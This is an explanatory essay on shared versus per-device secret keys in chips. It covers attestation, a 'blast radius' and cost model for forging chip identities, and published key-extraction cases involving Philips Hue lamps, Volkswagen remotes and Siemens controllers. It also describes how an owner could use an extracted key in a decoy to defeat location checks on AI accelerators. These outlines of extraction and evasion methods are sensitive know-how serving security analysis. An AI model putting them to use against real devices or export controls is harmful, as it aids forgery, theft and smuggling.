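# Shared and per-device keys in secure chips, and how much one extracted secret exposes

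## How a chip proves its identity with a secret key

Many modern chips contain a secret key, a long number that the chip uses in calculations but never sends out. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, gives examples that include payment cards, SIM cards, transport tickets and the security modules of phones, laptops and servers. One important use of such a key is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity and the firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls it) or settings it is using. Anyone who gets the key out of the chip, which engineers call extraction, can make the same signatures on any computer and can impersonate any other chips that hold the same key.

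Take a company that sells devices with a machine-learning model on board and wants to stop customers from copying the model. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general account of attestation, give this as one of their standard cases. The model sits on each device in encrypted form, and the company's server releases the decryption key only to a genuine device in a proper state. But the server never sees the device. It receives bytes over a network, and a program on an ordinary laptop can send the same serial number, model name and firmware version as the real thing. What the laptop cannot send is a signature that requires the device's key, so the signature is what the server checks. The company is the verifier here, meaning whoever checks an attestation and acts on the result. (Birkholz and colleagues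 give the checking and the acting to two separate roles, which different organisations may fill.)

### The steps of an attestation

The verifier first picks a new random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip, which must include it in whatever it signs. Without the nonce, anyone could record one valid reply and replay it for years. With it, the verifier knows that the chip signed after the nonce was sent, but not how old the signed facts are, since a chip may record its firmware version when it starts up and sign that record weeks later. A signed timestamp would be more exact, but it needs a clock that the machine's owner cannot turn back, and in many current designs the only clock is outside the chip's protected area.

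The signed facts are mostly measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from an entire piece of software that changes completely if a single bit of the software changes. The chip has to measure code before running it, because running code could report a false value for itself. Chips therefore work in stages. Code in read-only memory, which nobody can alter after manufacture, hashes the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel before starting that. Each stage has to sign its result or store it where the next stage cannot change it. Nothing on the chip measures the first stage, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer about that code.

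The chip then joins the nonce *c* to the measurements *m* and computes a signature

s = Sign(d, c ‖ m),

where *d* is its private key and ‖ means that one string follows the other. It sends back *m*, *s* and a certificate. The verifier, using the matching public key *Q*, runs Verify(Q, c ‖ m, s), which succeeds only if whoever made *s* had *d*.

A valid signature is not enough to prove a chip's identity, because anyone can generate a key pair and sign with it. The verifier must also know that the public key *Q* belongs to a real chip. A certificate, signed by the manufacturer, states that a given public key belongs to a given device. In practice, certificates form a chain. *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2026) describes three levels as quite common. A root key signs certificates for a few subordinate authorities, which sign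 the certificates of individual devices. The verifier checks the device's certificate with the subordinate authority's public key, then checks the subordinate's certificate with the root public key, the only key it needs beforehand. The middle level allows the root key to stay offline under lock while the subordinate authorities sign at the speed of a production line.

A valid chain shows that the manufacturer certified this key, but not who owns the chip. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a business that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network. Checking for "a healthy laptop from the right manufacturer" is too weak a test for this, so the business also needs a record of its particular devices.

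Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with a list of known good values and checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in the chain, that is, told verifiers to stop accepting it. The manufacturer either publishes a list of revoked certificates or runs a server that answers for one certificate at a time. Both the list and the server's answers are signed and expire. Richardson points out that a manufacturer that loses its signing key, even if nobody stole it, can't issue new lists or answers, and once the last ones expire, all the identities that depend on them become invalid.

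This sequence is secure only if *d* stays secret. A thief who has *d* and the certificate can take any nonce, write in the measurement of any firmware on the approved list, and sign. The certificate chain and the measurement will both pass the verifier's checks. Only the revocation lookup can stop the forgery, and only after somebody has noticed and reported the theft.

### Symmetric keys and public keys

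Symmetric authentication is an older way to do the signing step that takes less computation. The chip and the verifier hold the same secret *k*. The chip computes a short tag, t = MAC(k, c ‖ m), where MAC stands for message authentication code, and the verifier repeats the calculation and compares the results. Anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so a leak from the verifier does as much damage as a broken chip. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a verifier to protect its stored symmetric keys from both reading and tampering, whereas stored public keys need protection only from tampering.

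A shared secret can work well enough when there is only one verifier. A SIM card shares a secret with the phone operator, and nobody else needs to check the card. Shared secrets become awkward when many parties have to check many devices. Suppose that 1,000 devices must recognise one another without a server between them. If each pair has its own secret, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 secrets, every device stores 999 of them, and each new device requires an update to all the old ones. A maker of cheap hardware is unlikely to do this. It is easier to put the same secret in all 1,000 devices. A secret shared by every chip in a product line or generation is called a fleet key. The alternative is a central server that stores each device's key or can recompute it, but then the devices need a connection and the server becomes a very attractive target for attackers.

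With public-key signatures, the same 1,000 devices each hold their own private key, plus the manufacturer's root public key, which is identical in all of them and not secret. Adding another device requires no change to the others. The RFC Editor's *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token*, a 2025 specification for chips that follow Arm's security design, allows either method but labels the symmetric one "NOT RECOMMENDED" because of the cost of managing the keys and the complexity of the protocols. The public-key method also creates work for the manufacturer, which must either run a certification authority to issue certificates, which some cannot afford, or do without certificates and notify verifiers of every new device's public key. The signatures can also be large. For Caliptra, an open design for a security block that companies can build into their own chips, the CHIPS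 Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* lists two certificates per chip, one with a 96-byte elliptic-curve signature and one with a 4,627-byte signature from ML-DSA, a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers.

Symmetric verification pushes designers towards putting the same secret in many devices. Public-key verification removes that pressure, but there are other reasons to share keys. One is privacy. Richardson notes that phone makers deliberately load the same attestation key pair into large batches of phones, because a phone with its own key could be tracked by anyone who saw two of its signatures and could tell that they came from the same phone. A secret shared by a limited group of chips in this way is a batch key. Encryption is another reason to share keys. If a manufacturer wants to ship a single encrypted firmware file to a whole product line, every chip in the line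 must be able to arrive at the same decryption key.

### Where the secret sits

A chip has few places to keep a number while the power is off. The most important are fuses, microscopic links that each store one bit and that the factory can burn once and never restore. The factory burns them after the chip is made, so every chip can receive different values. The manufacturer prints read-only memory and circuit logic onto every die (the individual piece of silicon) through the same set of masks, so any secret in them is the same in all chips from those masks. One such secret is the Owner Root Identity Key in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes it as a constant built out of logic gates and hidden from software. The chip combines it with another secret key before using it, so knowing the constant alone would not be enough to sign anything.

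Fuses take up space, so designers use them sparingly. The CHIPS Alliance's fuse list for Caliptra includes 512 bits for the seed of the device's secret, 256 bits of additional randomness, and 384 bits for a hash of the manufacturer's public keys. The public keys are longer than the hash and not secret, so the chip can receive them from outside and check them against the hash. A few more bits let the manufacturer revoke one of its public keys.

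Someone with the right laboratory equipment may be able to open a chip and read its fuses, so some designs encrypt the secret fuse values. Engineers who presented Caliptra at Hot Chips (2023), a conference on processor design, described hardware that decrypts these values inside the block with "class keys". A key used only to encrypt other keys is called a wrapping key. Using one mostly moves the problem, because the wrapping key must also be somewhere on the chip, and if it is in the circuit logic, it is the same in every copy.

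Software on the chip normally cannot read any of these secrets. In the Secure Enclave, the protected subsystem in Apple's phones and computers, software can request encryption or decryption with a hardware key but cannot obtain the key, according to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*. Caliptra's firmware gets only a handle, which is a reference to a key, and the hardware can restrict a key to signing. An attacker who takes over the software can therefore use the key on that one chip for as long as the takeover lasts, but cannot copy it off the chip. Extracting the key usually requires attacking the hardware or finding a flaw in the barrier between software and hardware.

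A chip usually derives its signing key from the secret number stored in its fuses. It feeds that number and a label into a key derivation function, and the output is the new key. The same inputs always give the same output, so the chip can recompute the key at every start instead of storing it. To anyone without the secret, the output looks random and doesn't help in finding the secret or the keys that other labels would give. NIST, the US standards agency, has a formal recommendation on how to build such functions. One stored secret can thus supply many keys for separate purposes. Apple also mixes in bits that depend on the device's mode of operation, which keeps password-protected data out of reach when a phone starts in its firmware-recovery mode. An attacker who extracts one derived key gets only that key, but one who extracts the stored secret can compute all of them. A manufacturer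 can also give every chip a different key by applying the same kind of function to a single master key and each chip's serial number.

### Secrets that are on no chip

The manufacturer has two more secrets that each apply to the whole fleet: the private key that signs device certificates and the private key that signs firmware. A chip needs neither. To check an update, it needs only the public half of the firmware key or a hash of it, and the certificate it carries is already signed. A secure signature scheme prevents anyone from calculating a private key from its public key or signatures, so a laboratory could read out every fuse and gate of a chip and still not have these keys.

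The manufacturer keeps the keys that sign chips' certificates. In the CHIPS Alliance's provisioning scheme for Caliptra, the chip requests a certificate, and an outside authority signs it with a key held in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant computer that protects keys) on an isolated factory network. For the most critical keys, Richardson describes dividing the secret among *n* trusted people so that any *k* of them can reconstruct it. Adi Shamir, who invented the method, suggested n = 2k − 1, so that any three people out of five could reconstruct the secret, for example.

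If a certificate-signing key leaks, the thief can certify devices that never existed and impersonate any that do. A leaked update key, in Richardson's words, "compromises all the devices, not just a single device", and if the matching public key is stored in fuses, the hardware may have to be replaced. Either leak affects at least as many devices as a leaked fleet key. But the thief has to steal these keys from a company, where the weak points are procedures and software. *Tamper Resistance* recounts how Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking the IBM 4758, a leading security module of the time, used by banks, and never found a way through its hardware. They did find that a programmer with access to the host computer could make it leak keys by sending it a series of commands. At some banks, managers gave the maintenance engineer both halves of a divided master key to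 save themselves the trouble.

The distinction also limits what someone can do with secrets extracted from a chip. A person with a device's private key can falsely attest that the device is running particular firmware, but cannot write firmware that other chips will accept or issue a certificate. However, if the manufacturer authenticates updates with a shared symmetric key, every chip must hold the key that makes an update valid, so a person who extracts it from one chip can forge updates that the others will accept.

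Manufacturers have three basic ways to assign secret keys to chips. They can share one key across a whole fleet or a batch of perhaps 100,000 chips. They can keep a master key and derive a separate key for each chip from it. Or they can have each die generate its own key from physical randomness, with no copy outside the chip. One chip may contain more than one kind of secret. Since the A9 processor, Apple's Secure Enclave has generated its unique ID on the die and written it to fuses by a process that hides the number from Apple and its suppliers. The Secure Enclave also has a group ID, which is the same in every A15 processor. Extracting the unique ID would affect only one phone, but extracting the group ID would affect every device with that processor.

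## How to measure the damage from one extracted key

Apple's unique ID and group ID differ in how many chips one extraction affects, and a simple fraction expresses the difference exactly. Take a population of *N* chips and a key *k* that someone has extracted from one of them. Let A(k) be the number of chips whose attestations that person can forge with *k* and public information alone. The blast radius of the key is

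B(k) = A(k) / N.

Forging an attestation means producing a signed statement that a verifier accepts as coming from a particular chip. Public information includes the algorithms and the chips' serial numbers, public keys and certificates. Other secret keys do not count as public, even if they might be easy to get.

If all the chips hold one fleet key, A(k) equals *N* and the blast radius is 1. A batch key that *g* chips share has a blast radius of g/N, and a device key has a blast radius of 1/N. With a million chips and batches of 100,000, the three values are 1, 0.1 and 0.000001. A master key also has a blast radius of 1, even if every chip signs with its own key, because anyone who has the master key can compute every device key.

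The result depends on which population *N* describes. A fleet key for one chip generation has a blast radius of 1 within that generation, but 0.25 if verifiers accept four generations of equal size. If batches differ in size, a chip picked at random falls in batch *i* with probability gᵢ/N, and its key exposes the same share of the population, so the expected blast radius is the sum of (gᵢ/N)² over all batches. With one batch of 500,000 chips and five of 100,000, that is 0.25 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.30, although the average batch holds only a sixth of the chips. An attacker who can tell the batches apart will extract the key from a chip in the largest one, exposing half the population.

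### Other counts that people confuse with blast radius

Blast radius measures how many chips an extracted key compromises, but not how many verifiers a forger can deceive with it. Even if a device key compromises just one chip in a million, a forger can use it to deceive every verifier that checks only whether some genuine chip signed the statement.

This measure also leaves out exposed data. *Diffie-Hellman Picture Show* (2024), a study of phone calls over Wi-Fi, found that several phone operators were using the same ten private keys, which had come from their equipment manufacturer. Each operator could decode the others' traffic, and so could anyone who recovered the keys from second-hand equipment. The keys did not sign attestations, so their blast radius as defined here is zero, although the harm was large. Shared keys can also put firmware at risk. MITRE, an American non-profit research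 organisation, keeps a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, and its entry on shared update secrets, *TID-212*, cites the Siemens S7-1500 series of industrial controllers. An attacker with physical access to one controller could generate valid encryption keys for most of the series' firmware, then modify the firmware so that other controllers would accept it at start-up. To install it, the attacker would still need physical access to each of those controllers or a remotely exploitable flaw.

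Revoking a leaked batch key also harms the honest chips in the batch, because they all then fail their checks. If the attacker has one of the *g* chips, revocation harms the other g − 1, which is 99,999 chips in a batch of 100,000 and none with a device key. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, a web page about Android phones whose attestation keys have leaked, uses the term "blast radius" for this harm too. Google, on the Android Developers Blog (2022), gave the effect of revocation on consumers as a reason for changing how phones receive their attestation certificates. A manufacturer may also delay revoking a shared key to avoid complaints, which lets the forger keep using it.

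Manufacturers often share keys to protect privacy, so avoiding this harm can mean giving up some of that protection. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025), a proposal for cameras that sign their photographs, suggests a compromise in which each camera has several unique keys and picks one at random for each picture. An extracted key then still belongs to only one camera, and two pictures are harder to link to the same person.

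Finally, an extraction may remove one layer of protection from many chips without exposing any of them yet. Suppose every chip has a different device key in its fuses, encrypted under a wrapping key that all the chips share, as in some Intel processors. An attacker who extracts the wrapping key cannot sign anything with it, so its blast radius is 0. But the encryption no longer protects any of the *N* chips. An attacker who reads a chip's fuses can now decrypt its device key, so each later extraction takes less work.

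### The reach of a key and the reach of a method

Extracting a key also produces a method, and the two can affect very different numbers of chips. The key's reach is the set of chips whose attestations it can be used to forge, and the method's reach is the set of chips on which the same procedure would work.

*Atlas* (2026), a system for authenticating internet-connected devices from different manufacturers, gives every device its own private key and certificate, so that "a single compromised device does not affect the broader ecosystem". Extracting one device's key doesn't reveal the others, but the same extraction method may work on them, because devices of one model share the same circuits and usually the same software. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) points out that all chips in a family have the same layout.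 An attacker can buy one chip, use it to learn where the key is and how to read it, and then repeat the procedure on the target chips, even if each holds a different key.

An attack on AMD processors shows the difference between the reach of an extracted secret and the reach of the weakness that exposed it. The paper *faulTPM*, cited in MITRE's *TID-214*, describes how researchers extracted a secret unique to one chip by disturbing the supply voltage of AMD's built-in security processor. From this secret they could derive the keys that protect the stored data of the processor's trusted platform module, a component that holds keys and records how the computer started. Each secret exposes the data of only one processor, but the weakness is fleet-wide because every chip of the model has it.

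Some extraction methods are much easier to repeat than others. In *Class Breaks*, the security writer Bruce Schneier compares mechanical door locks with the electronic locks in hotels. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and the burglar must start again at the next door. With an electronic lock, someone may find a design flaw, make a card that opens every door, and publish the software so that people without the skill can do it too. Schneier calls this a class break. Two chips with unique keys may have equally small blast radii, but the attack may be much easier to repeat on one than on the other. Measuring this difference requires knowing how much work it takes to extract the key of one more chip.

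### What it costs to forge many identities

Let *F* be the one-off cost of developing a method, *c* the repeat cost of extracting the key of one more chip, and *g* the number of chips that share each key. An attacker who wants to forge *m* different chip identities pays

cost = F + c × ⌈m/g⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Each extraction yields one key, and each key covers *g* identities. For a fleet key *g* equals *N*, and for device keys *g* is 1. The formula counts identities and not statements. A forger can sign a million statements with one device key, but they all verify under the same public key, and a verifier that keeps records will see a single chip.

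Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million chips, that the method costs $5 million to develop and that each extraction costs $20,000. A reasonable target is 10,000 identities, because the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more AI chips. With a fleet key, or a batch key shared by 100,000 chips, one extraction covers all 10,000 identities and the total cost is $5 million + $20,000 = $5.02 million. With device keys, the attacker needs 10,000 extractions and the total cost is $5 million + 10,000 × $20,000 = $205 million. The table adds a smaller and a larger target, and a repeat cost of $100 per extraction for comparison.

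| Identities forged | Fleet key, c = $20,000 | Batch key (100,000 chips), c = $20,000 | Device keys, c = $20,000 | Device keys, c = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.02 million | $5.02 million | $5.02 million | $5.0001 million |
| 10,000 | $5.02 million | $5.02 million | $205 million | $6 million |
| 200,000 | $5.02 million | $5.04 million | $4.005 billion | $25 million |

At 10,000 identities and the higher repeat cost, device keys make the attack about 41 times as expensive as a shared key does. If the repeat cost falls to $100, they make it only 1.2 times as expensive, although the blast radius of each key is still one in a million. Device keys therefore protect well only while the repeat cost stays high. They double the attacker's cost when the repeat cost per chip times the number of identities (c × m) equals the development cost F, which here happens at $500 per chip. An attacker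 who needs just one identity pays about the same under every arrangement, so the only useful defence against them is a high development cost.

Smart card evaluators already separate the effort of a first attack from the effort of repeating it. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, has evaluators score an attack in two phases. "Identification" covers working out the attack and demonstrating it once. "Exploitation" covers repeating it on another unit, using a script from the first phase. Time counts for more in exploitation, where taking more than a month scores 8 points, compared with 5 in identification. If the first phase has already exposed a master key common to all units, exploitation generally scores no points, because the script can contain the key.

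Under ENISA's rule, publication has very different effects on shared and unique keys. A forger who uses a published fleet key pays nothing, while one who uses a published method for extracting device keys saves *F* but still pays *c* for every chip. ENISA assumes that the first attacker shares everything, but acknowledges that this is a worst case because rival criminal groups may not. The scheme is limited as a measure of scale because it adds the points for the two phases. It therefore rates the difficulty of reaching a second card and does not distinguish an attacker who wants two cards from one who wants 10,000.

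Realistic values of *F* and *c* are hard to find, but *Tamper Resistance* gives some for smart cards. Reverse-engineering services in China charged about 30 cents per logic gate, so a simulator of a typical card with 100,000 gates would cost $30,000. After that, cloning each further card costs as much as reading its memory. Anderson expected the total cost of cloning a card to fall through the tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps into the thousands.

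Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator, has 80 billion transistors, or 20 billion gates at Petrie's conversion of four transistors per gate. At the same 30 cents per gate, copying them all would cost $6 billion. An attacker would therefore look for a way to find the key without understanding the rest of the chip, which is the purpose of the laser technique from 2021. The cost of developing it depends much more on the design of the small block around the key than on the size of the chip.

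The formula can also test a common argument about AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, accepts that a nation state can probe a chip and edit its circuits, but argues that doing this to each of thousands of chips would be economically implausible even for a state. Petrie's main adversary is a covert non-state project with a budget of $1 billion. At a repeat cost of $20,000, that project could afford 49,750 device keys. Extracting 10,000 keys would exceed its budget only if each extraction cost more than $99,500. Ansari may be right about circuit editing, which is slow and delicate work, but we can't judge the argument without an estimate of the repeat cost, and it could fail if someone found a cheaper way to read the key.

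Time limits an attacker as well as money. If each extraction occupies a workstation for a week, 10,000 of them take about 192 workstation-years, and finishing within a year would require nearly 200 workstations with trained staff. Some methods destroy the chip. *Tamper Resistance* describes stripping a chip layer by layer and staining its fuses to make them visible, and notes that this method is usually of little interest when every device has a different key. An attacker who would otherwise have kept using the chip must add its price to *c*.

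Designers can raise *c* as well. For secrets that have to be on a chip, Petrie advises making each one unique and spreading them over thousands of separate security blocks, so that an attacker needs many extractions to defeat one chip. Petrie prefers to store only public keys on the chip, which leaves no secret to extract. That is possible for a chip that only checks licences, but a chip that attests needs a private key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls a measure tamper-resistant if it raises the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all of them. By that definition, a device key might be tamper-resistant against an attacker who needs 10,000 identities but not against one with the same budget who needs only ten.

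### A key that is useless without a second secret

The words "public information alone" in the definition matter most when a key is useless by itself. The constant in OpenTitan's circuit logic is one such key, so its blast radius is 0. One half of a split master key also has a blast radius of 0, but someone with both halves can forge attestations for the entire fleet.

A blast radius of 0 is therefore safe only if the second secret is hard to get separately. It was not at the banks that gave one engineer both halves. Two secrets in the same chip may be no more separate than that. If one attack reads both, it makes no sense to assess them one at a time. The sensible unit is everything that one extraction yields, so the definition should apply to the whole set of secrets S:

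B(S) = A(S) / N,

where A(S) is the number of chips whose attestations someone can forge with all the secrets in S together. If S contains a shared constant and a fuse value unique to one chip, B(S) is 1/N. If both secrets are the same in every chip, B(S) is 1.

The blast radius can also change after the extraction. If an attacker holds one half of a divided master key and a former employee posts the other half on the internet, the second half becomes public information. The blast radius of the first half then goes from 0 to 1, though nobody has attacked another chip. Anyone who records a blast radius of 0 should also record what it depends on.

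A wrapping key needs a further correction, because extracting it lowers the repeat cost. In the example of a million chips with unique device keys, if reading a chip's encrypted fuses costs $100 and getting past the encryption accounts for the other $19,900 of the repeat cost, extracting the shared wrapping key cuts the cost of forging 10,000 identities from $205 million to $6 million, plus the cost of extracting the wrapping key itself. Blast radius doesn't reflect this drop, because it stays at 0 for the wrapping key and one in a million for each device key.

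### An attacker who owns the chips

With AI accelerators, the attacker may be the owner, who has lawfully bought thousands of chips and wants to move some to a forbidden place, rather than the outsider considered so far, who has to obtain chips. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes how extracting a key would help the owner. Under current proposals, servers at known places send a challenge to a chip and time its signed reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. An owner who has extracted the chip's key can put it in a decoy, leave the decoy at the approved site to answer the challenges, and ship the real chip elsewhere.

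*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 American indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. They allegedly shipped servers to China and deceived inspectors with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. A replica like this could answer a cryptographic challenge if it had an extracted key, but not with stickers alone. How hard it would be to get such a key is uncertain, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that it is unclear how well Nvidia has secured the private key in the H100.

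When the attacker is the owner, each device key still has a blast radius of 1/N, but the danger depends on the share of the owner's chips that a key exposes rather than of the world's chips. An owner of 10,000 chips from a single batch of 100,000 can forge attestations for all of them with one extraction, although the key's blast radius is only 0.1. If the 10,000 chips come from all ten batches, the owner needs ten extractions at a total cost of $5.2 million. The formula's ⌈m/g⌉ is the minimum number of extractions, for an attacker who can choose which identities to forge. An attacker who needs particular chips must extract one key for every batch that contains them.

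An attacker who owns the chip also avoids a protection that unique keys usually have, which is that somebody notices the theft. ENISA gives the example of a smart card that holds only individual keys, in a system that deactivates them within days of the card being reported lost. An attack that takes a week is then impractical. With system-wide keys, an attack that takes a year may still succeed, because blocking the lost card does not stop it. An owner will not report the chip missing and can attack it for as long as it remains useful. The verifier must discover the extraction some other way before it can revoke the key.

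The owner does have a new cost to consider, since each forged identity is worth only as much as the freedom to move one chip. Call that value *v*. With device keys, the scheme pays off if m × v is greater than F + c × m. If *v* is larger than *c*, this happens when

m > F / (v − c).

With a development cost of $5 million, a repeat cost of $20,000 and a value of $30,000 per moved chip (again an illustrative figure), the owner breaks even at 500 chips with device keys and at 168 with a batch key that covers all the owner's chips. If the repeat cost is higher than the value of moving a chip, extracting device keys is never profitable, but extracting a shared key still is if the owner has enough chips.

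*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper about online crime, draws a similar line between attacks that take about the same effort however many victims there are and attacks that take effort for each victim. It concludes that attackers who have to spend effort on each victim must choose targets of above-average value. A chip owner who had to attack each chip separately would start with the newest and most powerful ones. A government that wants chips for a weapons programme may value each one at far more than its market price, so it might keep going at a cost per chip that would stop a smuggler.

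## Keys shared by a whole product line or batch

If thousands of chips hold the same fleet key, an owner who lacks the resources to attack each one may need to extract the key only once. Engineers at large companies have still chosen fleet keys for light bulbs, cars, factory controllers and processors.

### Why engineers choose a fleet key

Two devices with a shared secret can check each other's messages offline, without certificates and with very little computation. Some products have little computing power or bandwidth. *Lock It and Still Lose It* (Garcia, Oswald and colleagues, 2016), a study of the radio remotes that lock and unlock cars, found 4-bit processors in older Volkswagen remotes, which sent about 1,000 bits per second. The encrypted part of each message was 8 bytes long. At that rate, sending a typical 64-byte elliptic-curve signature would alone take about half a second.

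A public-key design would therefore fit this product badly. But a car remote doesn't need a fleet key either, because only one car has to recognise it. The car and its remotes could share a secret that no other car has, just as each SIM card shares its own secret with its phone operator. Signatures suit a manufacturer that sends updates to millions of devices. The devices only have to check the signatures, and Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues point out in *IoT Goes Nuclear*, a study of Philips light bulbs, that even 8-bit processors can handle some kinds.

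A fleet key also lets a manufacturer publish one encrypted firmware file for a whole product line. Public-key cryptography can't fully replace it here, because someone who compromises one unit can read the firmware of all of them, however the manufacturer arranges the keys. But if the manufacturer signs the file, someone who extracts the decryption key still can't write a version that other devices will accept. In *Critical Architectural Vulnerabilities in Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 Series*, Red Balloon Security recommended such signature checks to Siemens, along with firmware encryption under keys that each device generates for itself.

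Identical units are also easier to make, because the factory writes the same data to each one and keeps no record of which unit received what. Per-device keys add a step on the production line, and a public-key design also requires signing certificates. The saving matters most for very cheap products. A factory that already writes a serial number to every chip can write a key in the same step, but it must then protect its copies of the keys or avoid having any.

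Of the reasons for sharing keys, privacy is the only one that ordinary device keys can't satisfy at all, because a unique key makes its device traceable. Manufacturers who share keys for privacy generally share them across a batch instead of a whole product line. Their solutions come after the four fleet keys below, which were shared for the other reasons.

### Light bulbs and car doors

Philips Hue lamps receive firmware updates by radio. To find out how a lamp recognises a genuine update, Ronen and colleagues wrote a program that posed as a lamp and asked for one. The program received the same file whatever identity it claimed, so they concluded that one key protected at least all the lamps of a model. They took some lamps apart and measured how much power the chip drew while it checked a doctored update. Small differences in power depend on the secret key, and from these the researchers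 worked out the key within a few days, using equipment that cost a few hundred dollars. Philips had set the chip to block outside reads of its memory, but the researchers didn't need to read it.

The lamps used AES-CCM, which uses one key both to encrypt a message and to compute the tag that proves its origin. Anyone with the extracted key could therefore both decrypt and forge updates. As a test, the researchers decrypted an old update, changed some of its text, encrypted it again with a new tag and sent it to a lamp, which installed it.

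The number of lamps that shared the key is uncertain. Ronen and colleagues suggest that Philips shipped millions of smart lamps in 2015, assuming they made up 5% of its lighting division's consumer sales. But consumer sales were 7% of the division's €7.4 billion, and 5% of that is about €26 million, or two million lamps at an average price of €13. The key also belonged to only one of several models the company sold, so hundreds of thousands of lamps per key may be a better guess.

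Because every lamp held the key that made an update valid, an infected lamp could in principle prepare a malicious update for its neighbours. The researchers had also found a bug that let one lamp take control of others at a distance, so they had both parts of a worm that could spread from lamp to lamp without the internet. They tested the parts separately and deliberately never combined them. To estimate how many lamps a city would need for the worm to reach most of them, they used a result from percolation theory, the mathematics of random connected networks:

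N = 1.128 × A / (π (D/2)²),

where *A* is the area of the city and *D* is the distance over which one lamp can infect another. For Paris, with an area of 105 square kilometres and an assumed range of 100 metres, *N* is about 15,000 lamps. The result is very sensitive to the range. Philips engineers told the researchers that it might be less than 30 metres in a dense city, and at 30 metres the same formula gives about 168,000.

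Philips released an update in October 2016 that cut the takeover range to about a metre. Ronen and colleagues report no change to the key. A leaked update key is awkward to replace because the manufacturer would have to send the new secret in an update encrypted with the old key, which anyone who has that key can read. Sending a public key avoids this problem because it doesn't need to be secret, but the manufacturer still has to reach each lamp before an attacker does. An attacker's firmware could refuse all later updates, and Philips would then have to replace the lamp.

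The researchers thought that shielding a light bulb against power measurements would usually cost too much, so they recommended limiting what a leaked key could do. If each bulb had a different key, an infected bulb could not encrypt firmware for the next one. The update standard that Philips used already allowed a separate key for each bulb, and only the company's servers would need extra software.

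Volkswagen's remote controls show how long a shared key can stay in use. When a driver presses the button, the remote encrypts its identifier, a counter and a code for the button. The car decrypts the message and opens if the identifier is on its list and the counter has moved forward. The counter stops a thief from opening the car by replaying a recorded signal. Garcia and colleagues bought several of the control units that receive these signals, copied out their firmware with standard programming tools for car processors, and found the keys in it. Three schemes, found in models from about 2004 to 2016, each had a single key for every car worldwide that used the scheme. An older scheme had no key and relied on its scrambling method staying secret. One of the ciphers had an effective key length of about 92 bits, which is too long to guess, but that gave no protection once the key had been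 read from the firmware.

The key lets a thief decrypt and forge the remote's signals, but opening a particular car also requires that remote's identifier and current counter. The remote broadcasts both whenever the owner locks the car. A thief with a $40 receiver can record one button press from up to 100 metres away, decrypt it with the worldwide key and make a working copy of the remote. Each additional car requires one new recording. The copy locks and unlocks the doors but does not start the engine, which Volkswagen protects with a separate system.

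Volkswagen and its sister brands sold almost 100 million cars between 2002 and 2015. Garcia and colleagues analysed four of at least seven schemes and believed that the vast majority of these cars were vulnerable, though they couldn't test every model. A repair would have required new firmware or a new control unit in each car and, worse, new remotes for the owners. The researchers thought it unlikely that the company could do this soon, and could only advise drivers to stop using the remote and lock the door with the metal key. According to Volkswagen, its latest generation of cars uses individual keys.

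Individual keys are not enough if the cipher is weak. Garcia and colleagues also examined remotes that used the Hitag2 cipher, from Alfa Romeo, Renault, Ford and other companies. These remotes seem to have had separate keys, but a laptop could calculate one in a few minutes from four to eight recorded button presses. Each key exposed only one car, but a thief had to wait for just a few more presses than with a Volkswagen, so attacking each additional car took only slightly more effort.

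### Shared secrets inside public-key designs

Siemens adopted public-key cryptography in 2013 for its S7-1200 and S7-1500 controllers, small computers that run machinery in factories and power plants. But it built the same private key into every controller of a family. Siemens has since said that industrial systems had no practical way to manage and distribute separate keys at the time, and that it could not justify the extra work for the customers who install the controllers.

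Claroty's *The Race to Native Code Execution in PLCs* describes how the security company's researchers extracted the key. They had already found a flaw that let them run their own code on a controller, and they used it to copy the controller's firmware. They then located the function that reads the private key, made the controller call it, and put the result where they could see it. They discovered only afterwards that the whole product line shared the key, so extracting it from one controller exposed it for all of them.

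This key also allowed both decryption and forgery. An attacker could decrypt recorded traffic and stored settings, including a hash of the password that protects the controller, and use the hash to log in. They could also pose as the controller to an engineer's PC and change messages passing between the two. It isn't clear how many controllers were exposed. *Nope, S7ill not Secure* (Adir, Biham and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that Siemens has 31% of the world market for such controllers, but that figure covers all its models.

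Siemens could stop relying on the shared key because customers can update the controllers. New versions protect stored settings with a separate password for each device and encrypt communication with TLS 1.3, the protocol that also protects web traffic. To switch, customers had to install new firmware, update the project file on the engineer's PC and load it onto the controller again. In *Weak Key Protection Vulnerability in SIMATIC S7-1200 and S7-1500 CPU Families* (2022), Siemens also told customers to switch off the old form of communication, and listed one PC-based controller that it did not plan to fix. Siemens knew of no attacks that had used the key at the time.

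Adir and colleagues found a different kind of flaw in the new design. A controller did not check who was connecting to it and would send its configuration, including its own private key, to anyone on the network who asked. The key was encrypted, but if the customer had set no password, the encryption relied on an empty one. Each stolen key now belonged to a single controller, but the same method worked on all of them, and once someone had written the program, repeating the attack took almost no effort.

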